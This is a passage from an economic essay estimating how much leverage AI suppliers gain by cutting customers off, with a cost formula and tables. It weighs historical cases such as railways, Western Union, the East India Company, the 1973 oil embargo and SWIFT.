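4. Assume that AI keeps the same share β of total costs whatever its price. Multiplying the cost of AI work by some number *k* then multiplies total costs by *k*^β, and putting the factor from step 3 in place of *k* gives the result.

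If σ = 3 and ω = 50%, the cost of AI work rises by a factor of the square root of 2, or about 41%. For a firm that spends 5% of its costs on AI, total costs rise by about 1.7%. The table repeats the calculation for other values, keeping σ at 3.

| Share of supply lost (ω) | Cost of AI work multiplied by | Rise in total costs if β = 5% | Rise in total costs if β = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.7% | 19% |
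| 80% | 2.2 | 4.1% | 50% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 5.9% | 78% |
| 95% | 4.5 | 7.8% | 111% |
| 99% | 10 | 12% | 216% |

Power rises steeply as control becomes nearly complete. Going from 50% to 80% of supply adds 31 percentage points to the cost increase in the last column, and going from 95% to 99% adds 105. A small independent supplier can therefore matter far more than its market share suggests.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, use a more elaborate version of this formula to measure American and Chinese power over other countries. They set σ at 6 for most foreign goods and services but at only 1.78 for financial services, which are harder to replace. At 1.78, a bloc that supplies 90% of a country's foreign financial services can make them about 19 times as expensive by withholding its share, before counting any switch to the country's own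 banks. A bloc that supplies 80% can make them about 8 times as expensive. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a rival provider with a tenth of the market would let a small or medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure from the United States and its allies. So small a share would give the rival little power over the country.

The AI market has become less concentrated by one common measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. Du reports that it fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly the change from two equal suppliers to five. If one of five equal suppliers refused a customer, the customer's extra cost under the formula would be 0.6% when AI makes up 5% of its costs and 5.7% when AI makes up half. But all five suppliers might depend on one chip maker or answer to one government, and for a controller at that level ω could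 be close to 100%.

Power also grows with the share of the work that AI does. That share is still small for most firms. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American executives, found that firms expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025. If an employee costs $80,000 a year in pay and benefits, the 2026 figure is about 2.6% of that, and a smaller share of the firm's total costs. It includes hardware, training and technical staff, so AI suppliers receive even less. More than half the firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee. At that level, even losing 95% of supply would raise costs by less than half a percent.

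If AI comes to do most work, as some expect, β will rise towards the last column of the table and beyond, and a cutoff would cause a larger loss than the small one it would cause today. But even with a β of 50%, one supplier among many has only modest power, so lasting control would require concentrated supply as well as dependence on AI.

The value of σ is less certain. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) reports that Belgian manufacturers' unit costs rose by about 0.3% for each 1% of suppliers they lost. If the 1% is a share of costs, this corresponds to a σ of a little over 4 for ordinary supplies. The evidence for AI is mixed. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once, which should make it easier to replace one of them. But in the working-paper version of their study, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues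 (2025) found that most firms concentrate on a single model, and their preliminary estimates of how strongly purchases respond to price in the short run were just above one. This response is not the same as σ, but it is a reason to try low values of σ. If β is 5% and ω is 95%, costs rise by 3% when σ is 6 and by 35% when it is 1.5.

ω should be measured across all the suppliers a firm could buy from, not just those it buys from now. Otherwise, a firm that buys everything from one supplier would have an ω of 100%, and the formula would give it an infinite loss, even though it might be able to open an account with a rival the same day.

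The harm from losing access also depends on whether the firm's competitors lose it. If a whole industry faces 7.8% higher costs, its firms can pass much of the increase on to their customers. A single firm probably cannot, because its competitors have no reason to raise their prices. If its profit margin is 5%, denying access to that firm alone could ruin it while barely affecting the economy.

### Small inputs and large losses

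Step 4 of the derivation assumed that AI keeps the same share of costs when it becomes expensive, an assumption that is badly wrong for some inputs. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares electricity production with the retailer Walmart, each of which had sales of about 4% of American GDP. For a very small disruption to either, the loss to the economy is that share multiplied by the size of the disruption. Sales are a poor guide to the loss from a large disruption, because shoppers can go to other shops but a factory without electricity stops.

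EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* explains that a shortage of an essential input such as electricity or oil makes its share of spending soar, while trouble at Walmart makes Walmart's share fall. Baqaee notes that oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, so a further cut of the same size would have done about four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972. When Baqaee and Farhi took this rise into account, their estimate of the harm from the oil shocks of the 1970s increased from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output. The larger figure is still modest, but the shocks never cut off the oil supply completely.

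A firm that needs a fixed amount of AI for everything it produces is like the factory. Suppose AI accounts for 5 of every 100 it spends, σ is 3, and it loses 95% of supply. The cost of AI work rises to about 4.5 times its old level, so the firm's AI bill goes from 5 to about 22 and its total costs rise by 17%, compared with the formula's 7.8%. If it loses only half of supply, its costs rise by 2.1%, close to the formula's 1.7%. The formula is therefore least reliable for the severe cutoffs that people worry about most, and it breaks down when σ is 1 or less. Clayton and colleagues note that a producer in that position cannot operate after losing access to any one of the inputs.

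The formula can also overstate the harm. If people can take the work back, a firm will use less AI as it becomes expensive. Suppose AI accounts for half of a firm's costs, and the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour is 2. Losing 95% of supply then raises costs by 63%, compared with 111% in the table, and even a complete cutoff would only double them. But this protects the firm only while it can find people who know how to do the job. If firms stop training them, as Carvalho fears, the same cutoff would do more harm each year.

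### Time, retaliation and bluff

The formula compares a buyer that has adjusted to a cutoff with one that never suffered it, so it leaves out the weeks before the buyer adjusts. Clayton and colleagues likewise say that their estimates concern the medium run, after producers have rearranged their purchases. The first weeks may be much worse, particularly for AI, because customers cannot stockpile answers as countries stockpile oil. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, its customers had no reserve of either. A downloaded open-weight model does work as a reserve, and use does not deplete it, though it becomes outdated.

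With more time, buyers find unexpected substitutes. After Russia cut off Germany's gas in 2022, the German economy adapted far better than predictions of collapse suggested, as Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) show in *The Power of Substitution*.

Buyers who expect a threat can also prepare for it. Clayton and colleagues find that governments prepare too much, because each one ignores how its retreat from trade harms the others. They also find that a dominant country can gain by committing in advance to limit its demands, since other countries then have less reason to build alternatives. Similarly, every customer an AI supplier punishes gives the others a reason to test a rival's model, so a supplier that wants to keep its leverage should use it sparingly.

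A supplier that refuses a customer also loses its sales to that customer, who may be able to retaliate, for instance by withholding data centre space. If carrying out a threat would hurt the supplier more than it would gain, the threat may be a bluff. But Clayton and colleagues point out that someone who threatens many targets over time may carry out such a threat against one of them so that the others believe later threats. A developer with thousands of customers could bear to lose one for that purpose, while a customer that depends on the developer for half its work could not easily bear being cut off.

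## Who gained from steam, railways and electricity

The companies that sold steam engines, rail transport and electric power seem to have kept only a modest part of the wealth they made possible, even though a supplier that others cannot do without looks well placed to exploit them. In *No, Anthropic Won't Be the Only Company Left* (August 2026), the MIT economist Christian Catalini used this history to answer the rumour about Amodei.

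He argues that general-purpose technologies, which are used across a whole economy, tend to go through the same stages. People see an impressive early version and conclude that its first owners will dominate everything. Investors then pay for far too much capacity, and many lose their money in a crash. The capacity survives, and others can use it cheaply. Most of the gain goes to people who own the complementary assets, because those stay scarce after the technology becomes plentiful.

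### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and Parliament extended the patent to 1800. He and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged mine owners a third of the value of the coal they saved by replacing the older Newcomen engine. Mine owners could have kept the old engine, which capped what the partners could charge, so even under the patent the owners kept two-thirds of the saving. After 1800 any engineer could copy the design.

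Catalini describes the gains in the cotton industry, where yarn prices collapsed. He writes that cotton goods made up about half the value of British domestic exports by 1830.

This is weaker evidence about steam than it looks, because spinning machines did much to lower the price of yarn, and many early mills drove them with water wheels. The export figure also measures the size of the cotton trade, not how mill owners, their customers and the engine builders divided the gain. Still, Boulton and Watt held a legal monopoly over the best engine for three decades, which made them rich but did not give them control over the industries that used it.

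An inventor who patents a design has to publish it, and the monopoly ends on a known date. An AI developer can keep its weights secret indefinitely, so its customers have no expiry date to wait for and depend on rivals catching up.

### Railways

Catalini says that American railways in 1890 earned a private return of 3.5% a year, compared with a social return of 48%. The estimates come from Hornbeck and Rotemberg's *Growth Off the Rails* (2024).

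The private return is the annual income of the railways' owners and lenders as a percentage of what the railways had cost. Profits and interest, after some corrections, came to $285 million a year on a cost of $8.1 billion. The social return also includes two gains that went to other people: higher farmland values, worth $414 million a year, and higher productivity in the rest of the economy, worth $3.2 billion a year. The owners and lenders received about 7% of the combined gains.

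Most of that total comes from the productivity gain. In a textbook market, a factory expands until spending another dollar on materials, wages and equipment brings in only a dollar. American manufacturers stopped well short of that point, spending about 80 cents for each dollar of revenue, perhaps because they could not borrow enough or faced little competition. Cheap transport led them to produce more, and each extra dollar they spent produced more than a dollar of value for the country. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that national productivity in 1890 would have been 26.7% lower without railways.

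This estimate assumes that, without railways, people would have left the United States, or never come, until those who remained were as well off as they were with railways. In the model, this makes the population 66% smaller. If the population stays the same, the productivity loss is only 5.5%. If markets had worked as textbooks describe, there would have been no such loss. The table repeats the calculation for each case, keeping the gain to landowners at $414 million.

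| The United States without railways | Yearly productivity gain from having them | Social return | Share the railways kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 66% smaller | $3.2 billion | 48% | 7% |
| Population 33% smaller | $1.7 billion | 29% | 12% |
| Population unchanged | $0.7 billion | 17% | 21% |
| Markets already efficient | None | 9% | 41% |

The two middle rows overstate the railways' share because they leave out workers, who in those cases would have been 22% and 33% worse off without railways. The railways therefore probably kept well under half of the value they created, but the 7% figure deserves little weight. It has been fairly stable, but that does not test the assumption about population. An earlier version, summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute, had a social return of 43% and a share of 8%, and Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation*, repeats the 48%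 social return.

Two estimates suggest that landowners did well from railways. In their working paper *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck estimate that American farmland would have been worth 64% less without railways. Catalini's estimate is 60%.

The 3.5% return may be too low, because railway companies of the time often overstated what their lines had cost. If so, the social return would rise in proportion, and the railways' share would not change. Capital was also earning less elsewhere. According to an article from the Independent Institute, investors in the transcontinental lines probably would not have made more money in other businesses, even though those lines eventually went bankrupt.

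Competition still explains much of why shippers gained. Companies built competing lines with borrowed money, then cut their rates to fill the trains. The same Independent Institute article cites the economic historian Albert Fishlow's finding that the average charge for carrying a ton of freight one mile in 1890 was 42% of the 1870 level, though prices in general also fell. According to Catalini, the financial panic of 1893 pushed more than 100 railway companies into receivership. Their creditors had good reason to keep the trains running, so shippers continued to benefit from the lines after the builders had lost their money.

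Shippers could use competition between railway companies to get better terms, but they had no good substitute for railways. Hornbeck and Rotemberg find that additional canals would have made up only 12% of the productivity lost by having no railways. They also estimate that doubling all railway rates would have lowered productivity by 8.7%, about a third of that loss. Customers would have been better off paying double than doing without, and a single owner of every line could have charged far more than the competing companies did. In the earlier formula, ω was modest for most companies in most places but close to 100% for all of them together.

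### Standard Oil against the Pennsylvania Railroad

Some customers were strong enough to defeat a railway. Catalini's main example begins in 1876, when Tom Scott ran the Pennsylvania Railroad, the largest freight carrier in the world. Most of its oil traffic came from Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's refining company. Then the Empire Transportation Company, an affiliate of the railway, began refining oil too.

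Rockefeller demanded that Empire leave the refining business. Scott refused, so Rockefeller moved his oil to rival railways. The Pennsylvania Railroad cut its rates to win other shippers, and one of Scott's lieutenants recalled that the rebates sometimes exceeded the whole freight charge, meaning the railway was paying some customers to let it carry their oil. The Great Railroad Strike of 1877 then drained the railway's treasury. Scott gave in, and Standard Oil bought Empire's assets. Within months, Standard was collecting 20 cents from the Pennsylvania for each barrel of crude the railway carried, including competitors' barrels.

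Rockefeller could send Standard's oil by another line at once, but Scott could not find the Pennsylvania another customer of that size, and the railway had to pay for its track and debts whether or not the oil came. Empire's move into refining put the railway in competition with Standard and lost it Standard's business, a risk included in the earlier calculation of when to enter a trade. The strike was bad luck, and Scott might have held out longer without it.

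Standard Oil's dealings with the railways are good evidence that owning the infrastructure does not mean owning the market. Power passed from the railway owners to Standard Oil, which controlled most of the demand. The case is much less reassuring about concentrated power, because Standard Oil used that power to collect a charge on its own rivals' freight.

Catalini compares Standard Oil to any business in the AI market that has valuable private data and a large volume of work it can send to another supplier. He compares companies that build AI applications to Sears. Its founder, Richard Sears, started out as a railway station agent and built a mail-order business that depended on the railways. Its sales grew from $750,000 in 1895 to $50 million in 1907.

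### Electricity

Catalini writes that electric motors supplied under 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899 and almost 80% three decades later. Both figures are sound. Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, record about 494,000 horsepower of electric motors in 1899 out of a total of 11 million, or 4.5%. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, puts the 1929 share at about 78%.

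Devine explains how factory owners gained from switching from steam to electricity. In a typical steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron shafts along the ceiling of every floor, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Every shaft turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. A broken shaft could stop a whole room. At first owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. Later they installed a motor for each small group of machines, and eventually one for each machine. They could then run one machine without turning all the shafts, and reorganise the factory around the work.

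The power company could not reorganize the factory because it only sold current. The factory owner controlled the building, the machines and the order of work. These were the complementary assets, and most of the improvement came from changing them.

Manufacturing productivity grew faster once electric motors were common. Catalini says growth in output per worker rose from 1.5% to 5.1% a year. An index of output per hour that Devine reproduces implies growth of about 1.2% a year from 1899 to 1919 and 5.6% from 1919 to 1929. Electricity was not the only cause, because manufacturing changed in many other ways in the 1920s.

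*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) isolates the effect of electricity better. It compares industries that used a lot of energy with those that used little, both near early hydroelectric plants and far from them. By 1920, being near a plant was associated with a 10% larger rise in productivity for the heavy users than for the light ones.

Fiszbein and colleagues also find that labour's share of income fell, at least at first. Electrification increased both output and jobs where firms were small, but where firms were large, productivity rose without adding jobs. They argue that these large firms widened their profit margins instead of producing more. The gains to electricity's customers could therefore go mainly to the owners of large factories, with much less going to their workers and the people who bought their goods.

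Factories could generate their own electricity instead of buying it from a power company. In 1899 about 63% of motor capacity ran on current that factories generated themselves, according to Atack and Bateman's figures. The share was still 36% in 1929, long after central power stations had become common. A factory owner who found the power company's price too high could buy a generator, much as a business today can run an open-weight model on its own computers.

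The share of motors shows how widely electricity spread, and the productivity data show what factories did with it, but none of these figures measures how much of the gain the power companies kept. Catalini's claim that the factories captured the gain is plausible, but he has no estimate for electricity like the one for railways.

### What innovators keep

The Yale economist William Nordhaus made a broader estimate, covering American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 rather than a few famous technologies. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports his finding that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total gain from innovation.

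When an innovation lowers costs, the innovator can hold its price and keep the saving as profit, or competition can force the price down so that buyers get the saving. Nordhaus estimated this split from the way productivity gains affected profits and prices. Innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first, but their share shrank as others copied them, so the average over an innovation's whole life was 2.2%. If the share shrank by a fifth each year, for instance, an innovator that began with 7% would have less than 1% after ten years. A revised version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), added estimates for major industries and came to the same conclusion.

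He also tested what investors seemed to believe during the internet boom. If technology companies could have kept 90% of the gains they created, their value should have risen by about $6 trillion. Their value rose by close to that amount between 1995 and 2000, so shareholders were paying as if the companies would keep nearly all the gains.

The 2.2% is an average, and a few innovators may keep far more. If AI produced gains of $50 trillion a year, roughly what Hadshar says the world spends on labour, even 2.2% would be $1.1 trillion. That is about 1% of world output and more than any company earns at present, although several AI developers would probably share it.

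The political scientist Jeffrey Ding similarly argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, and that dominating the newest industries mattered less. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, for example, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts among ordinary manufacturers. Ding gives much of the credit to the institutions that trained large numbers of engineers.

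Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, makes a similar case for the computer age. The Soviet Union directed its electronics industry centrally from Zelenograd, while Silicon Valley firms competed to try different ideas. Central planners could manage a process they understood, but they lacked the local knowledge to choose well when nobody yet knew what would work.

If Ding and Frey are right, a government that hoards AI will probably hold back its own economy. But a company could spread AI widely without losing control of it. A manufacturer who bought a steam engine or a lathe could take it apart and learn to build one, but a supplier that hosts AI could serve every firm in a country and still be able to switch it off.

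### How far the history carries over

Steam, railways and electricity are only three cases, and people remember them as general-purpose technologies because they spread. A technology whose owner had kept it scarce would be much less likely to be remembered that way. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj name several industries, including aerospace, personal computing and disk drives, in which a few firms have often dominated even though the technology became far better and cheaper and spread widely.

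Catalini's own account of the car fits this pattern too. More than 700 American firms entered the industry, but by 1941 only three large companies and a few independents remained. Oil refiners and the suburbs also gained, as he stresses, but the three companies still dominated carmaking.

Low returns may also reflect regulation. Public authorities set the rates of many electricity companies, so modest profits at those companies are poor evidence that customers bargained well. Regulation matters less for the railway estimate, because federal railway regulation was only three years old in 1890.

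Owners of infrastructure can have leverage even when their returns are low. The railways earned a return of 3.5% in 1890, but losing all of them would have been a disaster for the country. Some infrastructure owners did use their position to gain political power.

Finally, none of these technologies could do its customers' work. Boulton and Watt could not have taken over the mills by withholding engines from their owners, whereas AI that supplied management and skilled labour would itself provide some of the complementary assets that let customers keep the gains from earlier technologies. No earlier supplier had this option, so how far this will go cannot be determined from the historical record.

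### Catalini's prediction for AI

Catalini expects AI to follow the earlier pattern. He thinks AI models are hard to protect and easy for rivals to learn from, so the money will go to whoever owns whatever limits their large-scale use. He expects routine work to use cheap tokens, metered like electricity. More valuable work will draw on a business's private records and experience, and the business will keep much of the profit by combining those with an open-weight model. He expects many competing AI systems to exist side by side, and writes that Anthropic may become one of the most valuable companies in the world but will never be the only one.

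This requires open-weight models to stay close behind the frontier and most buyers to reach a point where a better model is worth little more to them. Programmers had not reached that point in early 2026. The newsletter Interconnects described coding agents as the first very large market where buyers would keep paying a substantial premium for a better model. It also predicted that developers would delay releasing their best models to outside programmers, partly to make them harder to copy. If they do, rivals will have less to learn from, and the gap could widen.

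Businesses also have to keep their private information away from the developers. Catalini thinks businesses are becoming more careful, and that the most valuable thing to keep is the continuing record of what an AI system did and whether it worked, because that record improves the next version. Open-weight models make it easier to keep information private. Frank Nagle, one of the economists who compared open and closed models on OpenRouter, told MIT Sloan that companies are mistaken if they fear that using an open model means sending their data elsewhere, because they can run the model on their own servers.

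The supply of chips and data centres has to grow as well. Catalini accepts that shortages may concentrate power in the short run. But everyone can see where the shortages are, and high prices give investors a reason to build more, even if building takes years.

Azoulay and colleagues start from the same theory and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They agree that patents and secrecy will not keep rivals out for long, but they think the established companies already control the complementary assets, including computing power, private training data and the systems that run models for customers. Each user also gives the leading model information that can improve it, so early success can lead to more. They expect a few companies to control the models while newcomers build applications on top. Both essays put the same weight on scarce assets and differ mainly on who will own them.

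Regulation could decide who gains from AI. Catalini warns that costly rules would favour developers large enough to pay for compliance, and that limiting what open models may do would weaken those developers' main competition. He grants that the safety concerns behind such rules may be sincere and important.

He also makes an exception for fields such as computer security, where a small lead is very valuable and frontier developers can charge a lot for it. He thinks the state limits their power in these fields, because it can demand access or even take over a company.

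AI developers are already moving into finance, health, law, design and accounting. Catalini expects this to push their customers towards open models, just as Empire's move into refining pushed Standard Oil to other railways. Standard Oil could switch because the other railways went where it needed to send its oil. An AI developer's customers will be able to switch only if another model can do their work about as well.

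## When control of infrastructure did bring power

Many customers, unlike Standard Oil, had no second supplier. The people who controlled the railways, telegraphs, oil and payment networks these customers depended on sometimes gained influence over legislatures, elections and foreign policy, in addition to making money. The East India Company came to govern much of India.

These cases are consistent with the argument from utilities, which is only that suppliers failed to gain lasting control over the economies that depended on them. They refute a looser claim that people often make instead, that suppliers of essential services never had political power. Because all the cases involve controllers known to have gained something, they show which conditions made power possible but not how common it was.

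### The telegraph and the election of 1876

In 1866 Western Union absorbed its last two large rivals. Nonnenmacher, in *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry*, calls the company the first nationwide industrial monopoly, with over 90% of the market. It was allied with the Associated Press, a news service owned by newspapers. Blondheim, in *Rehearsal for media regulation*, notes that only a small minority of Americans used the telegraph, but almost everyone who could read saw the news that the Associated Press sent over it.

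Lasar (2011) describes how Western Union and the Associated Press protected their alliance. The Associated Press promised never to support a competing telegraph company in return for exclusive access to Western Union's network. Its member newspapers promised to use no other news service, and a new paper could join only with the support of existing members in its region. When the economist Henry George tried to start a paper in San Francisco, the Associated Press refused to supply him. He set up his own news company in Philadelphia, but Western Union cut him off from the only telegraph line to the West, and the business collapsed.

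The 1876 US presidential election, between the Republican Rutherford Hayes and the Democrat Samuel Tilden, depended on disputed returns from a few states. The Associated Press's coverage was strongly biased towards Hayes, according to *News Over the Wires*, Blevins's summary of Blondheim's book. Tilden's supporters called it the "Hayessociated Press".

A more serious charge is that Western Union secretly gave leading Democrats' telegrams to an agent of the Associated Press, who passed what he learned to Hayes's advisers. Lasar repeats the charge, but seems to get the name of the agent, Hayes's friend William Henry Smith, wrong. In another version, which History News Network takes from Tim Wu's book *The Master Switch*, information reached the Republicans on election night through the *New York Times*. HarpWeek gives a more innocent explanation, that Democratic leaders asked the *Times* for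 its count that night and its editor deduced that they were unsure of winning. Hoogenboom, in *Disputed Election*, adds that Associated Press dispatches had given Florida and Oregon to Hayes.

In public, Western Union defended its customers' privacy. *Reversing the whispering gallery of Dionysius* (Jepsen, 2014) recounts how its president, William Orton, refused to give a House committee the telegrams of Louisiana's Republicans. He complained that Congress wanted his staff to become spies. The House threatened the company's executives with prison, and in January 1877 they surrendered about 3,000 telegrams. A commission of eight Republicans and seven Democrats then awarded every disputed vote to Hayes. Jepsen thinks the fight over the surrendered telegrams did little to change the result, but that judgment does not cover the alleged leak. Hayes won by one electoral vote, so even slight help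 from a leak could have mattered, though nobody has shown that it did.

Western Union's influence over Congress is easier to establish. Nonnenmacher writes that members introduced bills to regulate the telegraph, or to set up a public one, in almost every session, and that the company's lobby blocked nearly all of them. The company remained powerful even as its service got cheaper. The average price of a message fell from $1.09 in 1867 to 30 cents in 1900. Other prices also fell for much of that period, but 30 to 40 percent of the company's revenue was still profit.

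While customers depended on the telegraph network, they never found a way to bypass it. A rival, Postal Telegraph, held 10% to 20% of the market at various times without threatening Western Union's lead. The telephone weakened Western Union more than Postal Telegraph did. According to *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (Hochfelder, 2011), historians usually date Western Union's decline from an 1879 contract that left the telephone business to the Bell company. Western Union still carried 64% of telegraph traffic in 1938, but by then the telephone had made the telegraph much less important.

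### California's railway and the railways' clocks

The Southern Pacific Railroad had a firmer hold on politics, but over a smaller area. By the late 1870s the company and its partner, the Central Pacific, controlled more than four-fifths of California's track. Farmers in the inland valleys had no other practical way to send crops to market. The railroad set different rates for different towns and goods, so it could reward some shippers and ruin others.

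The railway also gave free passes to legislators and judges, paid friendly newspapers and influenced the party conventions that chose candidates. One of its founders, Leland Stanford, served as governor and later as a United States senator. In 1879 a new state constitution created an elected commission to set railway rates, but the commission did little for three decades, and many Californians believed the railway controlled it.

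The railway did not always win. In 1897 Congress refused to let the Central Pacific put off repaying its government loans, and a federal board chose San Pedro for the Los Angeles harbour over the site the Southern Pacific wanted. The historians William Deverell and Richard Orsi have both questioned the critics' picture of the railway as an all-powerful "octopus". But the railway still had enough influence in 1910 for Hiram Johnson to win the governorship by promising to kick it out of politics. The next year his allies strengthened the commission and gave voters the power to propose laws and remove officials.

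The Southern Pacific had held its influence over California for more than 30 years when Johnson took office. A rival line, the Santa Fe, set off a fare war in the 1880s but did not end that influence. Voters were able to end it because the railway had never been able to abolish elections.

Railways also showed that a supplier can set a rule for the public without the power to order people to follow it. On 18 November 1883 the railway companies of the United States and Canada replaced dozens of local times with a few time zones, and many clocks struck noon twice that day. Angelo presents this as a sign that the era's industrialists could "control time itself".

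That exaggerates the railways' power. The companies could change only their own timetables, and no law required towns to follow them. Most towns did because people wanted to catch trains, but people in Detroit were still arguing about it in the twentieth century. Congress gave the zones legal force in 1918. The standard has outlasted the railways' political power because hardly anyone would gain from changing it, but the railways could not use it to force concessions from towns.

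AI companies may acquire the same kind of influence. Segal suggests in *The AI Balance of Power* that they could set technical and safety standards that pre-empt or constrain government action. Such standards could outlast any one developer's lead, and their importance would depend on what they covered. A common format for tool calls, like the time zones, would matter far less than a common rule about which political questions a model may answer.

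### The company that governed India

The English East India Company came closest to general control. A royal charter of 1600 gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia, and for a century and a half it was mainly a trading company with forts. After its army won the battle of Plassey in 1757, it chose and removed rulers in Bengal. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces.

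From then on, the company could use taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more people to tax. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of some 200,000 men, mostly Indian, and it made laws, ran courts and fought wars. At least within India, it seems to have reached the self-sustaining threshold that the idea of escape velocity describes.

But the company remained subject to the British state. Parliament used its need for a government loan in 1773 to start supervising it, took away its monopoly of trade with India in 1813, and ended its commercial business in 1833. After the rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over its territory and army. Company rule had lasted 93 years from the grant of 1765, and its subjects remained under British rule afterwards.

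The company ruled Indians through force and taxation, not by supplying something they could not do without, and it was backed by a charter that kept English competitors out. Unless control of AI would also bring armed force or the power to tax, the case does not support the fear that an AI company could govern. Such power is close to Hadshar's worry about military AI, but very different from selling tokens.

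### Trade dependence and the oil embargo

A controller can gain influence without conquest or even threats. The economist Albert Hirschman explained how in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), written after Nazi Germany had used trade to gain influence over south-eastern Europe.

He distinguished two ways that trade adds to a country's power. The *supply effect* is that imports such as oil and metals make the country stronger, especially in war. The *influence effect* comes from the ability to stop trading. If a large country and a small one trade, and stopping would hurt the small one much more, the small one has a reason to keep the large one satisfied. That reason is stronger if the small country gains a lot from the trade, if finding other partners would be slow and costly, and if the people who profit from the trade have political influence at home.

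In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's exports went to Germany, but Bulgaria accounted for only 1% to 2% of Germany's trade. Germany often paid well for crops that Bulgaria could not easily sell elsewhere. This helped Germany by making it harder to replace as a buyer and by giving Bulgarian exporters their own reasons to want good relations with Berlin. Similarly, an AI supplier seeking influence over a country might offer it unusually cheap access, and local firms that had built products on that access would lobby on the supplier's behalf.

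In a 1978 essay, Hirschman criticised his younger self for neglecting how dependence can undermine itself. A small country that depends on a large one gives the relationship constant attention, while the large country has many others to manage. The small country may work much harder to end the dependence than the large one does to maintain it.

The oil embargo of 1973 is a good test of both ideas. In October, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab producers cut their output and stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands, which they accused of supporting Israel. By January the price of crude oil had risen from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12.

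The producers earned enormous sums and won some diplomatic support, as the European Community and Japan issued statements in November that moved towards the Arab position. But the producers did not secure their main stated demand, Israel's withdrawal from the territory it had occupied in 1967, and most of them lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974.

Arab producers could reduce the world's oil supply, but they could not choose which countries went short. One country's oil can replace another's, so oil companies sent Arab oil to permitted buyers and other oil to the two countries on the blacklist. The shortage therefore spread across all importers. Hosted AI is harder to redirect because each customer needs an account that the supplier can close. However, an approved customer might secretly resell access.

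Importers then spent years reducing their dependence. They created the International Energy Agency and built up emergency stocks. France turned to nuclear power, carmakers improved fuel economy, and companies drilled in Alaska and the North Sea. OPEC, the larger cartel that included most of the embargo's organisers, produced about half the world's oil in 1973 and less than a third by 1985. The oil price collapsed the next year. High prices probably did as much as fear of another embargo to cause these changes, which took more than ten years, and the exporters remained very rich during that time.

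### Watching the network and closing it

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) studied a form of power that depends on networks more than on goods. In *Weaponized Interdependence* they argue that global networks tend to develop hubs, because each new user gains most by connecting where others already have. A government with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use it, can then exploit the network in two ways. It can watch what passes through, which they call the *panopticon effect*, and it can deny others the use of the hub, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

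One of their main examples is SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium whose members are banks. It carries the messages that tell banks whom to pay, though it does not move the money itself, and more than 11,000 institutions use it. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began demanding SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. SWIFT later moved the storage of messages within Europe out of the United States, and in 2010 the European Union negotiated limits on American requests, which restricted the surveillance but did not end it.

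In 2012, under American pressure and a new European law, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks. Iran's oil exports roughly halved over about two years, though a European ban on Iranian oil and American penalties on other buyers caused much of the fall. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again, although European governments opposed the American decision.

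Several governments have tried to avoid depending on SWIFT. Russia started its own messaging system in 2014, and China opened a payment network in 2015. These helped when SWIFT disconnected selected Russian banks in 2022, but neither came close to replacing it, because a bank wants to be on the network that its partners use. A European scheme to let companies trade with Iran completed only one known transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

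SWIFT gained almost no power, and had tried hard to stay neutral. The power went to the governments that could give it orders. Control of AI could likewise benefit governments rather than the companies they give orders to, as the American order to Anthropic in June suggested. Segal puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025 at about 75%, measured by the performance of chip clusters, and China's at 15%. A third country that lost access to American computing, or to models that ran on it, would have few alternatives unless China was willing to sell.

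The two mechanisms that Farrell and Newman describe also apply to AI more closely than to finance. A payment message contains an amount, a sender and a recipient, while a request to a hosted model may contain a company's plans or a ministry's draft policy. Whoever can read such requests learns more than they would from payment messages, and can work out whom a cutoff would hurt most.

### China's rare earths

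Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which are used to make the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China dominates their refining. Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) puts its share at about 70%, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) puts it at more than 90%.

In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. In October it announced wider controls covering more elements and some products made abroad with Chinese materials. Global Rift compares this reach to long-standing US rules on semiconductors.

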